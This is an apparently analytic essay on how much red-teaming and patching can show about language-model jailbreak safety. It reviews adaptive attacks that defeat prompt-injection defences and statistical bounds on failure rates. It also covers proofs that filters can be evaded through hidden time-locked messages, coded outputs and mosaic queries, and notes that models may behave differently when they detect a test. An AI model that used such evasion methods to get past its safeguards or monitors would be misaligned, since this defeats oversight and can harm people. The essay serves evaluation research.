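The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained against prompt injection, had a published attack success rate of 2 per cent, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case the researchers tried. So did Data Sentinel, a detector whose designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. RPO adds a protective instruction, tuned against known jailbreaks, to the prompt. Two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against it 96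 and 98 per cent of the time. The success rate was 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model's internal signals to interrupt harmful output.

MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers are the defenses most relevant to patching, because their designers generated attacks, trained a model on them and relied on that training to protect against attacks that were not in the training data. Nasr and colleagues compare the outcome with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a set of altered images prepared in advance also failed once attackers adapted. Training gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept searching for the strongest attack on the current version of the model during training, and even then only against the kinds of alteration they had included.

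Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. On the model Llama 3.3, the automated search beat MELON in 76 per cent of cases without knowing how it worked and in 95 per cent with full knowledge. People did better than the search in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that were also tried by the search, which succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

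Each success may have taken many failed attempts, so these figures do not show that most attacks get through. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, and did not try to measure how hard that was. The contest gives some evidence of the difficulty. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 per cent of submissions worked without a defence and only 0.4 per cent with MELON. In a scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the share was higher with PromptGuard (23.8 per cent) than without it (9.3 per cent). Participants varied in skill and effort, so small differences between these percentages mean little. But the result for MELON suggests that a defence can make successful attempts much rarer without stopping a determined group of attackers.

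This helps to explain why the results of *Rapid Response* and *The Attacker Moves Second* seem to conflict. Peng and colleagues tested their classifier on new variants, but no attacker watched how it responded and tried again. Nasr and colleagues' attackers could do that, but nobody repaired the defences while they worked. On a commercial service, both sides can adapt. A broad patch helps if the developer notices an attack early enough, though it may not stop the next attacker who studies the patched system.

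### Patches with narrow reach, and patches nobody made

A patch may cover many wordings of requests on one subject and do nothing for requests on another. The *AI Security Leaderboard* compares Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. When experts chose which techniques to combine, they found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains (chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking), Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

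FAR.AI tested the models from outside, so the reason for this pattern is uncertain, but a new safeguard aimed at biology would explain it. Such a safeguard would have been broadly effective within biology, since none of the 500 combinations of techniques in the expert-guided set was universal for that subject on Grok 4.5, though some may still have worked on individual requests. A red team that retested only biology would have seen a serious problem disappear, but would have had no reason to think that the model was safer on explosives.

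In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused every harmful request they put to it directly. But a jailbreak shared on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes to use. Two further attacks, which took roughly 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time, succeeded on 99.6 per cent of requests.

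Critics of red teaming should be careful with this example. If a developer patches a jailbreak and a reworded version still works, the patch was too narrow. If the old jailbreak still works word for word, the developer either made no patch or made one that had no effect on it. Struppek and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and in either case the test provides no evidence about how many other jailbreaks a working patch would have blocked. Somebody had already found and published this failure, but the developer had not fixed it.

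Failures found after release are also harder to repair in an open-weight model, because the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who keeps an old copy can go on using the same jailbreaks, even if the next version resists them.

A tester can tell a narrow patch from no patch by running the old jailbreak exactly as published and then trying the same technique in new words. When FAR.AI built its leaderboard, it expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so in most cases it adapted the technique and wrote a new prompt.

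### What can a falling count show?

The fall in 0DIN's count from 130 to 11 is good evidence that Anthropic's newer model resists many attacks that worked on its predecessors. It also shows that Anthropic removed most of the known failures, while DeepSeek apparently left at least one in place. The catalogue does not show how much harder the model has become to attack in other ways.

Assuming the count of 11 is accurate, the fall from 130 to 11 is consistent with three very different outcomes. If the developer removed the other 119 failures one at a time, and Opus 4.7 had 150 equally findable failures in all, about a fifth of them would remain. If it had 10,000, almost 99 per cent would remain, and an attacker who ignored the catalogue would hardly notice the improvement. If the patches instead closed whole families of attack, as Peng and colleagues' results suggest they sometimes can, they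 would also have removed many failures that nobody had recorded.

A new model may also have failures that its predecessor lacked, and catalogues of older attacks aren't designed to find them. For both reasons, known failures could fall to zero while unknown ones remained common. The record of patching therefore supports a moderate version of step 3. A patch's success against known phrasings is some evidence that it works against similar ones, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker will find after studying the patched system.

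A developer could learn more by measuring how long it takes to find a new failure. Ozment and Schechter could not do this for OpenBSD, because reports of security holes do not record how many people searched or for how long. Red teams can log their hours and attempts. They can also give the old and new models to equally skilled attackers who have not seen the list of patches. If those attackers need ten times as long on the new model, unknown failures have become harder to find, however many there are. If they need the same time as before, the developer has fixed known failures without making unknown ones much harder to find.

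## How much can a clean result prove?

When a red team searches hard for a new failure and finds none, the developer would like to conclude that few are left. Statistical methods can estimate how few, provided that the tests were roughly a random sample of the attacks that matter.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to an unknown share p of a large collection of prompts, and a tester draws n prompts from it at random. Each answer is safe with probability 1 − p, so if the draws are independent, all n answers are safe with probability (1 − p)^n.

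The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the rule gives 3/520, or 0.58 per cent, and the exact calculation gives 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which gives a bound of 0.14 per cent, or one in 701.

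A model with a true rate above the bound would pass the test less than one time in 20. That does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this model's rate is below the bound, because how confident anyone should be about a particular model also depends on what they had reason to believe before the test. Nor is the bound an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero.

Whether 0.57 per cent is good enough depends on how many people ask. If 1,000 customers a year try to get the plum cake recipe out of the bakery's assistant, the bound allows about six leaks. A large service that receives 10 million harmful requests a year could give 57,000 harmful answers and still be within the bound. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that even very unlikely outputs are almost certain to appear at a large enough scale.

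### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should move somebody who is undecided. Suppose the model's failure rate is either some unacceptable figure p or half of it, a reduction of the size that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

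Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate.

If n is again 520 and the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, a model with that rate would pass the test 0.5 per cent of the time, and a model with half that rate would pass 7.4 per cent of the time. The ratio is 0.07, so somebody who began with even odds between the two rates should, after a pass, give about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower one. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, the two models would pass 59 and 77 per cent of the time. The ratio is then 0.77, and even odds become only 1.3 to 1. At 1 in 10,000, both models would pass about 95 per cent of the time or more, so a pass barely changes the odds.

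The table gives the number of independent prompts, all answered safely, that Kaur calculates for each strength of evidence.

| What the clean result achieves | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
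| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator would need the bottom row if it started from even odds and considered releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Several existing test sets are large enough for that at a rate of 1 in 100, but at 1 in 1,000 the largest can only halve the odds.

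Halving the odds takes roughly 1.4/p prompts. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent tests, a clean result can't halve the odds for a harm rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for such harms developers should stop asking for larger test sets and look for another kind of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular weapons category is that rare, because nobody has good figures. The limit of 100,000 is only an assumption about budgets. With 10 million tests the boundary would be a hundred times lower, but the tests would have to be independent and all 10 million answers would have to be judged reliably.

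For common harms, Kaur's result favours the defenders of testing. She finds that at a failure rate of 1 in 100, a clean run through 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with exactly one failure. But both results favour a lower rate, because a model that fails 1 time in 100 should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate two or three times. For rarer harms, a single failure counts against the model, and below about 1.3 in 1,000 it is stronger evidence than a clean run. At 1 in 10,000, it carries 26 times as much evidence as a clean run.

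### A warning from aviation

Engineers who build software for aircraft had this problem long before language models. One standard for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a period of perfect running could show about such a requirement. They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no idea what the rate is. If the program has run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

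T / (T + t)

When t equals T, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure gives an even chance of another thousand without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

An observer who is already confident can claim more, but most of that confidence comes from somewhere other than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to expect a million hours of running after only a thousand hours of testing essentially has to believe in the million beforehand. A developer's good record doesn't justify that much confidence either. If five earlier products all met the standard and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 6/7 that the next one will.

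Fixing failures as they appear also has diminishing returns. On one military command-and-control system, testers fixed faults as they ran the software. Their total testing time grew nearly twelvefold from an earlier checkpoint, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, presumably because the faults that were easiest to trigger had been fixed first.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and thought the basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but that shifted the doubt to whether the testing equipment worked and whether the results had been judged correctly. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit, since what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can afford. For language models,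 prompts have become very cheap, but reliable judgments of the answers have not.

### When 520 prompts are not 520 tests

The rule of three assumes independent tests. Suppose a tester writes 25 prompts that all ask for the plum cake recipe as a scene in a novel, changing only the names of the characters. If the assistant refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others, so the last 24 refusals add little evidence.

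Test sets often contain families of this kind, because their makers build many prompts from one template. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how closely the results within a family agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the prompts in each family always succeeded or failed together, the 520 would be equivalent to 21, and the bound would be about 13 per cent. Kaur treats substituting the effective sample size for the actual one as an approximation, and recommends that published figures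 use a statistical model of the clustering.

Rewordings of a single request are likely to form such a cluster, given the overlap Zhou and colleagues found between wordings. Testing 1,000 wordings of one request therefore gives much weaker evidence about other requests than testing 1,000 separate requests.

Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response that counted as worse than a standard refusal under the judging rule. The 95 per cent interval for that share is 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Users receive individual answers, so the unreported figure is the one that matters to them.

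### A thousand rewordings out of 100 million

Suppose there are 100 million ways to rephrase one harmful request. A tester draws 1,000 at random, and the model refuses every one. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 per cent of the rephrasings, or 300,000, could still work.

More testing lowers the number slowly. The tester would need about 3 million clean results to bring it down to 100 working rephrasings. To rule out even one with 95 per cent confidence, the tester would have to try 95 million different rephrasings, because trying fewer would leave more than a 5 per cent chance of missing it.

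For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, which make more than 100 million valid combinations, and its random search tried 1,000 of them. For several models, none of the 1,000 was a universal jailbreak. The sampling doesn't support the conclusion that at most 300,000 of the combinations are universal jailbreaks for those models.

FAR.AI spread the 1,000 variants evenly over 23 core strategies, the techniques that carry the harmful request, rather than drawing evenly from the whole space. It chose the additions to each at random. A clean result therefore bounds the average rate across the strategies, with each strategy counting equally. Some strategies may allow far more combinations than others. If one accounted for most of the 100 million, only about 43 tests would cover it, and 43 clean results would not rule out a rate of nearly 7 per cent.

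A clean result also depends on how failure is defined. A variant that worked on half the requests in every domain would fall short of FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold. FAR.AI's automated judges also missed 23.6 per cent of the answers that human reviewers considered successful jailbreaks, and a third of those in biology. If the misses had been spread evenly, a variant that always worked in biology would have scored only 67 per cent and failed to qualify. The misses were evidently uneven, since FAR.AI found universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but a count of zero is still weaker evidence than it looks. FAR.AI acknowledges that it may have undercounted, though it found no sign that this changed the comparison between models.

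The test also left out adaptive attacks. A clean random search supports a bound of roughly 0.3 per cent, averaged over 23 strategies, on the share of prewritten combinations that these judges would recognise as universal. That is useful, but much narrower than a bound on all rephrasings.

### Attackers who choose where to look

Even a perfect random sample would measure only how often random attempts succeed. An attacker guessing at random would need about 333 attempts on average to find one of the 300,000 working rephrasings. But if those rephrasings all belonged to one family, an attacker who started with that family might need only a few attempts.

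In FAR.AI's tests on Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of random combinations of techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer put together from the same techniques. An upper bound on the success rate calculated from the random sample would have been correct for random attempts but far too low for that person's.

Nobody knows how closely the usual test sets resemble real attacks. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from real users. On two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and a test set could differ greatly from them and still closely match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the test sets.

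Attackers who can keep their progress are especially hard to test for. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents attempting a dangerous task with several stages. In one example, testers run the agent ten times from the start of each of four stages, and it fails every time. Those 40 failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 9 per cent at every stage.

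If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must pass all four stages in a row. At 9 per cent each, the probability is about 6 in 100,000, and the clean record supports the claim that the risk of completing the task stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps every stage it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record supports that claim for just 10 attempts. The same reasoning applies to a person trying to get past several safeguards. If the attacker loses no progress after a refusal and can tell from it which layer to work on next, a clean record supports the claim for far fewer attempts than if each refusal forces a fresh start.

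The guarantee also requires that the agent never has a better chance in real use than it had in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that their tests do not check this condition. It would often be false for an attacker who studies refusals and improves.

### Counting a campaign as one trial

A developer can respond by testing with attackers who also learn from refusals. Their prompts are not independent, since each depends on how the model answered the last. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as a single trial, even if an expert tries 100 prompts. A second trial needs a new operator who starts without knowing what the first one learned.

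One trial can still be worth a great deal. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean campaign is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one, so one clean campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, and two independent ones cut them 81-fold. If an unsafe model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts in a fixed test set without a failure to provide the same evidence as one clean campaign.

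Now suppose the campaign would break 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. Five clean campaigns together would then provide less evidence than one clean campaign in the first example. If it broke both kinds equally often, a clean result would provide no evidence. Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the formula, but they show why a red team's clean results aren't valuable just because it often breaks other models. The team also has to fail against acceptable models more often than against unsafe ones.

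Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, which means running the same campaign on models known to be unsafe and recording how often it succeeds. For safeguards, the developer could leave a known type of weakness in a copy of the system without telling the team. Kaur writes that laboratories often build reference models with dangerous capabilities but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires models already known to be acceptable. A developer who can only show that q₀ is below some figure can still calculate a minimum value for the evidence.

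The model may also behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If the target becomes more careful when it detects a test but the reference model does not, the campaign's success against the reference model will make a clean result on the target look more informative than it is.

Kaur's extension makes a much stronger case for red teaming than the arithmetic of fixed test sets does. But it measures how well a campaign separates two kinds of model, and puts no upper bound on how often other attackers will succeed. A clean campaign is good evidence about attackers with similar skill, time and ideas. The developer again needs an assumption linking the test to real use to draw conclusions about attackers whose methods the team would not have thought of.

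### Forecasting failures from the edge of a sample

The calculations so far record only whether each answer is a failure. This loses information, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary between attempts. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times may succeed on the thousandth, which makes it more worrying than a prompt with no realistic chance of success.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer will show the harmful behaviour. They convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above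 a given score should fall in roughly a straight line as the score rises.

The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. A test of 1,000 prompts gives some idea of the worst prompt in 1,000, and the researchers use the extended line to forecast the worst in 100,000.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the results on sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models of the time and versions of those models that had only had initial training. In most experiments, the harmful behaviour was producing one specific sentence, because the probability of that can be calculated without generating thousands of answers.

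Across all settings, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within that range 86 per cent of the time. The remaining forecasts could be far off, since the average error across all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind here, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* recommends scoring methods that can penalise them more heavily than high ones.

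In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled many Claude 3.5 Haiku answers to each prompt and looked for useful instructions in any wording. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also found that many prompts, each unlikely to work, can add up to a high overall risk.

This answers part of Kaur's argument, because her boundary applies to counts of failures, and a test that finds none can still contain the information that Jones and colleagues use. But a developer has to trust that the line stays straight beyond the data. With only ten points, the forecast is sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test. The largest extrapolation the researchers checked was about a thousandfold, while a popular service may receive billions of prompts.

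For rephrasing, the most important assumption is that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt, and they leave changes in the distribution to later work. The ten most effective prompts in a test may predict how effective the best of 100,000 more prompts of the same sort will be, but they cannot reveal a weakness to a new encoding if no test prompt used anything like it. The researchers suggest that developers could update the forecasts during deployment, which would at least include new kinds of prompt as they appeared.

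Some other methods for estimating failure rates must start from examples of the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that these examples can be hard to get when the failure is rare.

### Why two clean results may not be comparable

Every figure above depends on somebody deciding which answers count as failures. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then applied eight judging methods from these papers to the same 1,040 answers, which two older Llama models had given under one type of attack.

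The attack success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge and the model. A human reviewer put it at 4.2 per cent for Llama 2 and 5.0 per cent for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look weaker, while OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look weaker, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned weapons. The rate also depended on the threshold for success. When one judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3 per cent if only 5s did.

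A result can also be clean because the judge missed failures. If the judge detects only a share d of failures, the upper bound from the rule of three becomes 3/(dn). The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 answers that the reviewer counted as successful attacks. At that rate, a clean result on 520 prompts gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent. The moderation tool missed 35, which would raise the bound to about 2 per cent. These corrections assume that the reviewer's labels are correct, but Wan and colleagues relied on one person, who could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar subject was false.

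The instructions given to a red team also affect what it finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* compares 228 exercises and methods and identifies 13 ways their instructions and set-up differed, including length, definitions of harm and time limits. Some exercises lasted 30 minutes and others two weeks. The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 versions and had an AI attacker follow them, for a planned total of 22,500 attacks.

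Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. The success rate was 15.1 per cent when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 per cent when they did not. Both differences could partly reflect other features of the five originals, since the researchers did not add or remove examples and definitions separately. They did control which harm the instructions named, and changing it shifted the odds of success by a typical factor of 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. A low success rate may therefore reflect the assignment as much as the model, and if nobody asked a team to look for a certain harm, its results provide little evidence that the harm is absent.

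Red teams range from untrained crowdworkers to licensed professionals. The simulations kept the attacker's expertise fixed, so they cannot show how much it matters, but other evidence suggests that it matters a lot. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, missed a method that the researchers found themselves. The 500 expert combinations in the *AI Security Leaderboard* came from one person, so another expert might have found more or fewer universal jailbreaks.

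Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting a bound on one model's rate, even if the judge, instructions and team stay the same. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new model fails half as often as an old one that fails on 1 prompt in 100. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23 per cent.

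Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to do these calculations. Kaur looked at nine public safety documents for leading models and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and tests. None of the documents gave the information needed to correct for clusters of similar prompts.

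## Is there a proof that no safeguard can cover every phrasing?

A red team may find no working attack even though one exists. Some theorists have tried to settle in advance whether one exists, by proving that safeguards of a certain kind must fail on some prompt. If such a proof covered all safeguards, step 3 of the critics' argument would hold however well a developer trained its model. The proofs published so far rest on assumptions that limit which safeguards and models they cover.

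### A harmful part, however small

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture. The model learned from many kinds of text, so we can think of its output as the work of many different writers. Wolf and colleagues put the badly behaved writers in one group and everyone else in another:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

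P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the harmful part of the model and the rest of it, respectively, would assign to that text. α is the harmful part's share of the model before any prompt is entered. Refusal training makes α small.

A prompt changes the shares, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever part was more likely to have written it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the harmful part after a prompt are

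[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)]

Suppose α is one in a million, and the attacker writes sentences that are each twice as likely to come from the harmful part as from the rest. Each sentence then doubles the odds. After 10 sentences the harmful part's share is 0.1 per cent, but after 20 it is 51 per cent, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. After 30 it is 99.9 per cent. If the developer had reduced the starting share to one in a billion, the attacker would need only 10 more sentences.

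The theorem turns this into a guarantee. Some prompt brings the model's behaviour within ε of the harmful part's, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its length in sentences is at most about

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Here β is the minimum average amount by which each sentence favours the harmful part, measured as the logarithm of the probability ratio. In the example, β is ln 2, so the attacker needs about 25 sentences when ε is 0.1. If the model generates n answers and offers only the best, the attacker needs ln(n)/β more sentences. With the same β, an attacker would need four extra sentences against the chatbots in Ganguli and colleagues' study that chose the least harmful of sixteen answers.

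Wolf and colleagues also show how to find such prompts. An attacker can draw text from the harmful part of the model, and most samples will work if they are long enough. Nobody can separate out that part of a real model, so as a stand-in the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to express an undesirable trait, such as disagreeableness, and fed its sentences to the original. About three sentences were enough to change the original's behaviour, and a standard protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. An attacker could do the same with any open-weight model. But these traits were attitudes, and the experiment did not test whether the method would extract accurate dangerous instructions.

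Any model can be written as a mixture of two parts, so that assumption excludes no models. Two other assumptions are more restrictive. The harmful part must behave badly after every prompt, and it must stay distinguishable from the rest however long the text becomes. Wolf and colleagues could check the second only on their stand-ins. The theorem also requires α to be above zero. If a model has no harmful part, because it never learned the dangerous material or a developer removed it, that part's weight is zero and stays zero whatever the prompt.

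The theorem covers the model but not a separate classifier placed in front of it. Such a classifier may easily spot a prompt full of sentences typical of the harmful part. The attacker in this proof also adds text to a request rather than rewording it. The result therefore supports the claim that training alone leaves some prompt that works, but not that every harmful request has a short paraphrase that works.

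### A filter with less time than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that read prompts before the model does. The developer can train the filter by sending the model prompts and observing its answers. The filter must let nearly all ordinary prompts through, and it runs much faster than the model. Under a cryptographic assumption, there is a model with harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from ordinary ones.

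The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A sender can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but nobody can read it without doing a set amount of computation. The steps must be done in order, so extra processors do not help. The locked message looks like random noise to anyone who has not done the computation.

People can word an ordinary request in many natural ways, so an attacker can use the choice of wording to hide a message in a prompt that looks innocent. The attacker locks the message in a puzzle, which the model has time to solve before following the message, but the filter does not. A filter that could pick out these prompts would be getting information from the puzzle faster than the proof assumes is possible.

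In this setting the attacker can produce harmful prompts quickly, so the result shows more than that such prompts exist. But it proves only that some model has this weakness, and the model in the proof is designed to look for hidden messages and obey them. Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws which seemed artificial have led to real attacks before, such as the theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. That is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but not evidence that a particular commercial model decodes and obeys hidden messages. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) addresses deployed systems more directly. It describes the same gap in computing power between deployed filters and the models they protect, and argues that attackers can exploit it.

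If the filter has as much time as the model, it can solve the puzzle too, and the main proof no longer works. Ball and colleagues answer that a developer with such a filter could simply use it as the model, and would still have to make it trustworthy. Yet a developer could run a second copy of the model only to judge prompts. This would use a lot of computing power, and the copy might share the original's weaknesses, but the theorem does not rule it out. Ball and colleagues also have related theorems about more powerful filters, in which the model and the attacker cooperate through a cryptographic key. That setup is closer to a model somebody has sabotaged than to one whose users are searching for a phrasing that works. None of the results applies to a safeguard that reads the model's internal signals.

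Another of their theorems concerns filters that check answers, and it holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only when harm is very hard to recognise. In the proof, a hidden message makes an answer harmful, and no efficient filter can detect that message. Ball and colleagues note that a filter is trivial to build when anyone can easily tell whether an answer is harmful.

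They extend the argument to filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them, provided that a hidden watermark in the text would survive the edits. It might not survive if the filter completely rewrites the prompt into plain instructions, as Broomfield and colleagues propose.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports experiments on whether giving a filter more computation would eventually remove all harm. Some harm remained across several models and types of filter as the number of queries allowed to the filter grew. However, the experiments identified harmful answers by keywords, so some of the answers counted as harmful may have been harmless text that contained those keywords.

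### Codes and mosaics

A filter can easily recognise the recipe only if the model writes it in a form the filter can read. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that has access only to the model's answers, while the user may have agreed a code with the model. They assume that the model can apply any code it is given, and that a coded text is as harmful as the original if the recipient can decode it.

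Suppose the bakery's filter allows a certain weather report. Some code turns the plum cake recipe into exactly that report. A customer who knows the code could read the recipe in it, so the filter ought to block the report. The same argument applies to every other text of limited length, so a filter without the customer's code must block everything or allow everything. A more capable filter would have the same problem, because more computing power would not reveal the code.

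The proof relies on having a code for each pair of texts, which makes it less threatening in practice. The customer would already need the recipe to write down a code that turns it into that particular weather report. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would usually rely on a general code that works without knowing the answer. The output of a simple general code tends to look like gibberish, and a filter could block whatever it cannot read, though it would also block some harmless files. The customer also has to tell the assistant which code to use. The researchers say their strict result does not apply to a safeguard that checks the prompt and the answer together, and that they did not consider safeguards that use a model's internal signals.

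Even a filter that judges every answer correctly may fail to stop a mosaic, in which a user collects permitted parts and assembles them into a forbidden whole. The bakery's customer might ask in one chat how to stop plums sinking in a cake, in another how long a deep cake takes to bake, and in a third which spices go with plums. Each answer is ordinary baking advice. A filter that checks one answer at a time cannot connect answers from separate conversations, and neither can a red team that scores one answer at a time.

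In the most extreme version, the assistant is allowed to give only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". A user could still extract any text one binary digit at a time, if the model follows the instructions perfectly. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character recipe would take 8,000 questions, which a developer that monitors accounts would almost certainly notice. Ordinary mosaics need fewer questions but more knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the user must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who can get only individual letters from the assistant learns nothing, because they would already need to know the recipe to put the letters in order.

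Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access limits and monitoring, rather than rely on a better classifier to solve it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

They also appeal to a 1953 proof by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. He showed that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Models write programs, so no filter can correctly sort all the code they might write into harmful and harmless.

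*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows why with a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. The conjecture, which is still unproven, holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so a checker would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program. A checker that was right about every such program could decide whether any search will ever end, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.

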